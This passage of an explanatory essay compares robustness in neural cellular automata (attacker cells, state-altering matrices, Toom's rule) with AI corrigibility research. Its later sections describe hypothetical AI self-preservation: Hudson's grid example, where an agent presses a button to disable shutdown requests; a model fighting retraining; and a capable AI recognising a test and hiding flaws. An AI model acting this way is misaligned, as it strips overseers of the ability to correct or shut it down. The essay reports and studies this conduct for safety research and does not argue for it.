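| Lizard | Turn it red | 60% | Works at first, then unstable |
| Lizard, new cells multiply | Turn it red or remove the tail | 2 × 2 square | Full takeover |
| Grow-only lizard, new cells multiply | Stop decay | 3 × 3 square | Works |
| Grow-only butterfly, new cells multiply | Stop decay | 3% | Works |
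| Grow-only firework, new cells multiply | Stop decay | About 50% | Works |

The attackers replaced the lizard's own cells, and the final picture comes from the attackers' rule, so the takeovers don't show that the lizard's cells adopted a new target. The percentages also depend on how well training searched for an attack. A better search might find one that turns the lizard red with 10% attackers.

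In all these experiments the original rule was frozen. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, several networks keep learning while they compete for territory. According to *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), each network competing for a cell produces an attack vector and a defence vector, and the program compares each attack with the rival's defence. The cell's next state is a blend of the networks' proposals, weighted by their strength. A defence that works against a fixed attacker could fail against one that keeps learning.

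### Altering every cell's state

Randazzo and colleagues also tried changing the states of the lizard's cells without changing its rule. At every step, the program multiplied the 16 numbers in each living cell by a trained 16 × 16 matrix, A. Repeated multiplication can make a signal fade. For example, at a factor of 0.9 per step, a signal that isn't renewed falls to 12% of its original strength after 20 steps.

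Separate matrices turned the lizard red or blue, or removed its tail or legs. The one that removed the head also erased the white markings on the back. The researchers then varied the strength, k, of each change:

A(k) = kA + (1 − k)I

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. If A multiplies a signal by 0.9, then k = 0 multiplies it by 1 and k = −1 by 1.1. Reducing k from 1 to 0 gradually restored the tail, and negative values made it longer than normal, which the matrix had never been trained to do. Further below zero, the lizard grew without limit, perhaps because a factor above 1 compounds at every step.

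When the researchers stopped multiplying the cells' states by the matrices, the lizard returned to its original form. The matrices had changed the lizard's form without changing its target, and the researchers found no altered form that lasted. This is evidence that the target is in the weights, although a different change to the cells' states might still have lasted.

### Four kinds of robustness

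Researchers use "robust" for several properties that need separate tests.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving damage | Erase cells without regard to the rule | Damage-trained hearts undo 99% of the damage on average |
| Keeping the target | Run the system far beyond its training | Pool-trained pictures last 4,096 steps |
| Resisting hostile change | Let an attacker choose the disturbance | The lizard resists 10% fixed attackers but not four that multiply |
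| Accepting authorized change | Use the intended input and see whether the system follows | The goal-guided salamander changes direction |

Toom's rule sets each cell to the majority value among itself, the cell above it and the cell to its right. It survives random damage well but resists hostile change badly. Suppose every cell holds +1 in a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite sides connect. If an accident flips 199 cells at random, about 2% of the total, only about a dozen cells are wrong after one step, and these soon recover.

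An attacker who knows the rule can flip the same number of cells but choose one complete row and one complete column. The cell just below the row and just left of the column now has wrong values above it and to its right, so it flips. The cells to its left and below it flip at the next step for the same reason. The row and column persist because each cell in the row has a wrong neighbour to its right and each cell in the column has one above. After 197 steps the whole grid is −1, and the rule protects that value as reliably as it protected +1.

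Training can prepare a system for misleading signals, at least familiar ones. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained rings of 50 cells to agree on whether they had started with more 1s or 0s. Some cells then received scrambled messages from the rest. A rule trained with scrambling stayed about equally accurate however strong the scrambling was, while one trained without it became less accurate. Training had covered every strength in the test and used the same scrambling pattern, although Singh describes the result as robustness to unseen mismatch. It is therefore little evidence that the rule would withstand an attacker who invents a new pattern.

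### The case for robustness

A grown system can keep working when its parts fail because the cells around a wound can replace what is missing, whereas a machine with one central controller stops when the controller fails. When a system recovers to a known state, an operator can also check the repair more easily by comparing the result with that state.

Training for robustness can also improve generalization. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that noise, damage and changing targets during training helped automata solve puzzles unlike those they had trained on. Adding noise during testing improved their scores further.

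However, the shared rule is a single point of failure. If its weights contain a flaw, every cell has the same flaw, and no neighbour can correct it.

### Restoring the wrong target

A system that recovers from changes can also restore its defects. If the lizard's tail were a defect, the matrix that removes it would be a correction, which the lizard would undo as soon as the matrix was no longer applied. Two-headed planarians likewise regrow both heads in plain water. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes a similar concern about AI from the researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion is likely to persist.

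AI safety researchers call the disposition to accept correction corrigibility. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an AI no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels. The definition is limited to those channels because an AI that accepted every change would also be dangerous. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers would object whatever Anthropic's model Claude did, saying that nobody could correct it if it fought retraining and that anyone could turn it evil if it didn't. An AI that accepted only authorized changes would in principle avoid both problems, provided it could tell them from hostile ones.

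Hudson argues that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve that goal, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if it stops pursuing it. In one example, an agent must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while a detour to the button is worth 9. The agent does best by going straight and refusing, but if its designers forbid refusal, it does best by pressing the button.

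Hudson's solution rewards each route as if the agent had refused requests, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting them. Going straight and accepting is now worth 10 + δ, compared with 9 + δ for taking the detour and accepting, so the agent goes straight and accepts. The agent must also consider only its immediate reward, or it would still have a reason to protect its future ones. Hudson proves that the method works under stated assumptions, and it produced the intended behaviour in small grid worlds.

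Corrigibility itself requires some robustness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original conditions for corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015, include a tendency to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break. An ideal system would therefore restore the means of correcting it while letting people change its target.

Image-growing automata are only partly relevant here. The lizard doesn't predict that anyone will retrain it and has no way to prevent it. Anyone with access to its weights can change them, as Hartl and colleagues did to stretch their pictures. Its regrowth is therefore no evidence that a capable AI would scheme to keep its goals. But it does show that a correction can fail even when the system has no incentive to resist, because the correction changed the system's state and left the target in the weights.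 Removing a harmful component can fail in a similar way if other components compensate. Operators therefore need to test a correction after they stop applying it.

The comparison is looser than the shared word "basin" can suggest. Christiano and another researcher, Max Harms, have argued that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, because an almost corrigible AI would help its developers remove its remaining flaws. That basin consists of designs, and an AI moves towards its centre only if someone finds and fixes its flaws, whereas the lizard's basin consists of states that one fixed rule brings back to the same picture.

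*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this process would stop too early. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake, although it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the visible leaks are fixed, further lake tests reveal little, and the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs. The late decay of grow-only automata is a small example of this problem, although researchers could find that flaw by running them longer. The essay argues that a capable AI might recognise a test, and that training against visible failures could hide their cause. It accepts that better interpretability would improve the odds somewhat.

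### Levin's view and the engineering view

In his 2026 essay on alignment, Levin links the unplanned motivations he sees in simple systems to his view of where minds come from. He thinks people who build a body or a machine don't create a mind so much as help one enter the physical world. On this view, a system's real mind shows in what it does "despite the design", and training may have little influence on that mind. Levin is encouraged that the first major new ability his laboratory found in Anthrobots, small moving clusters of human cells, was healing. But he warns that nobody can guarantee other unplanned abilities will be as benign.

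Levin therefore compares aligning an AI to raising a child, which requires a balance between influence and freedom. He also doubts that anyone can align AI to "human values", because societies disagree about what those are. He argues that developers will have to choose some values and say which, though he doesn't claim that all values are equally good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a way to avoid encoding all of morality. This answers part of his objection, but someone still has to decide who may correct the AI.

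*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* proposes working on the signals that coordinate a society of humans and AIs, as taxes and subsidies do in an economy, instead of focusing on each agent's objective. The attacks on the digit classifier show a weakness in this approach. The classifier's cells were easy to redirect because they responded to shared signals, but they responded just as readily to false ones. The proposal also depends on agents continuing to respond to the signals.

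In the engineering view, a system's targets come from its training, and experiments can find them. Trained automata mostly support this, because changing the training changes what grows and how long it lasts. Levin's essay relies partly on the sorting-algorithm study, but the algorithms' different speeds are a simpler explanation for the clusters in that study.

*Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, 2025) presents a harder case for the engineering view. Stovold trained neural cellular automata to grow gecko patterns, each alone on an empty grid, then grew the geckos in pairs. Ordinary geckos often broke down and sprouted tumour-like growths. Geckos with an extra "identity" channel were more stable, and when two grew too close together, one sometimes moved away, although training had not included movement or neighbours.

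This movement looks like a motivation that nobody designed, but it was more common in geckos trained to reproduce three identity values than in those trained to reproduce one. Ordinary repair might also explain it. If a neighbour disrupts one side of a gecko while the other side regrows freely, the whole pattern could shift. Replacing the neighbour with a block of unchanging cells would help test this, because a gecko that was only repairing its outline should move away from the block too.

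Levin's practical advice to look for unplanned behaviour doesn't depend on his theory of where minds come from. He gives no method for predicting which motivations will appear, and calls the present tools for doing so deeply insufficient. The engineering view yields predictions, but only for conditions that someone thinks to test. For example, experiments on a solitary gecko would not have shown that it moves away from a neighbour.
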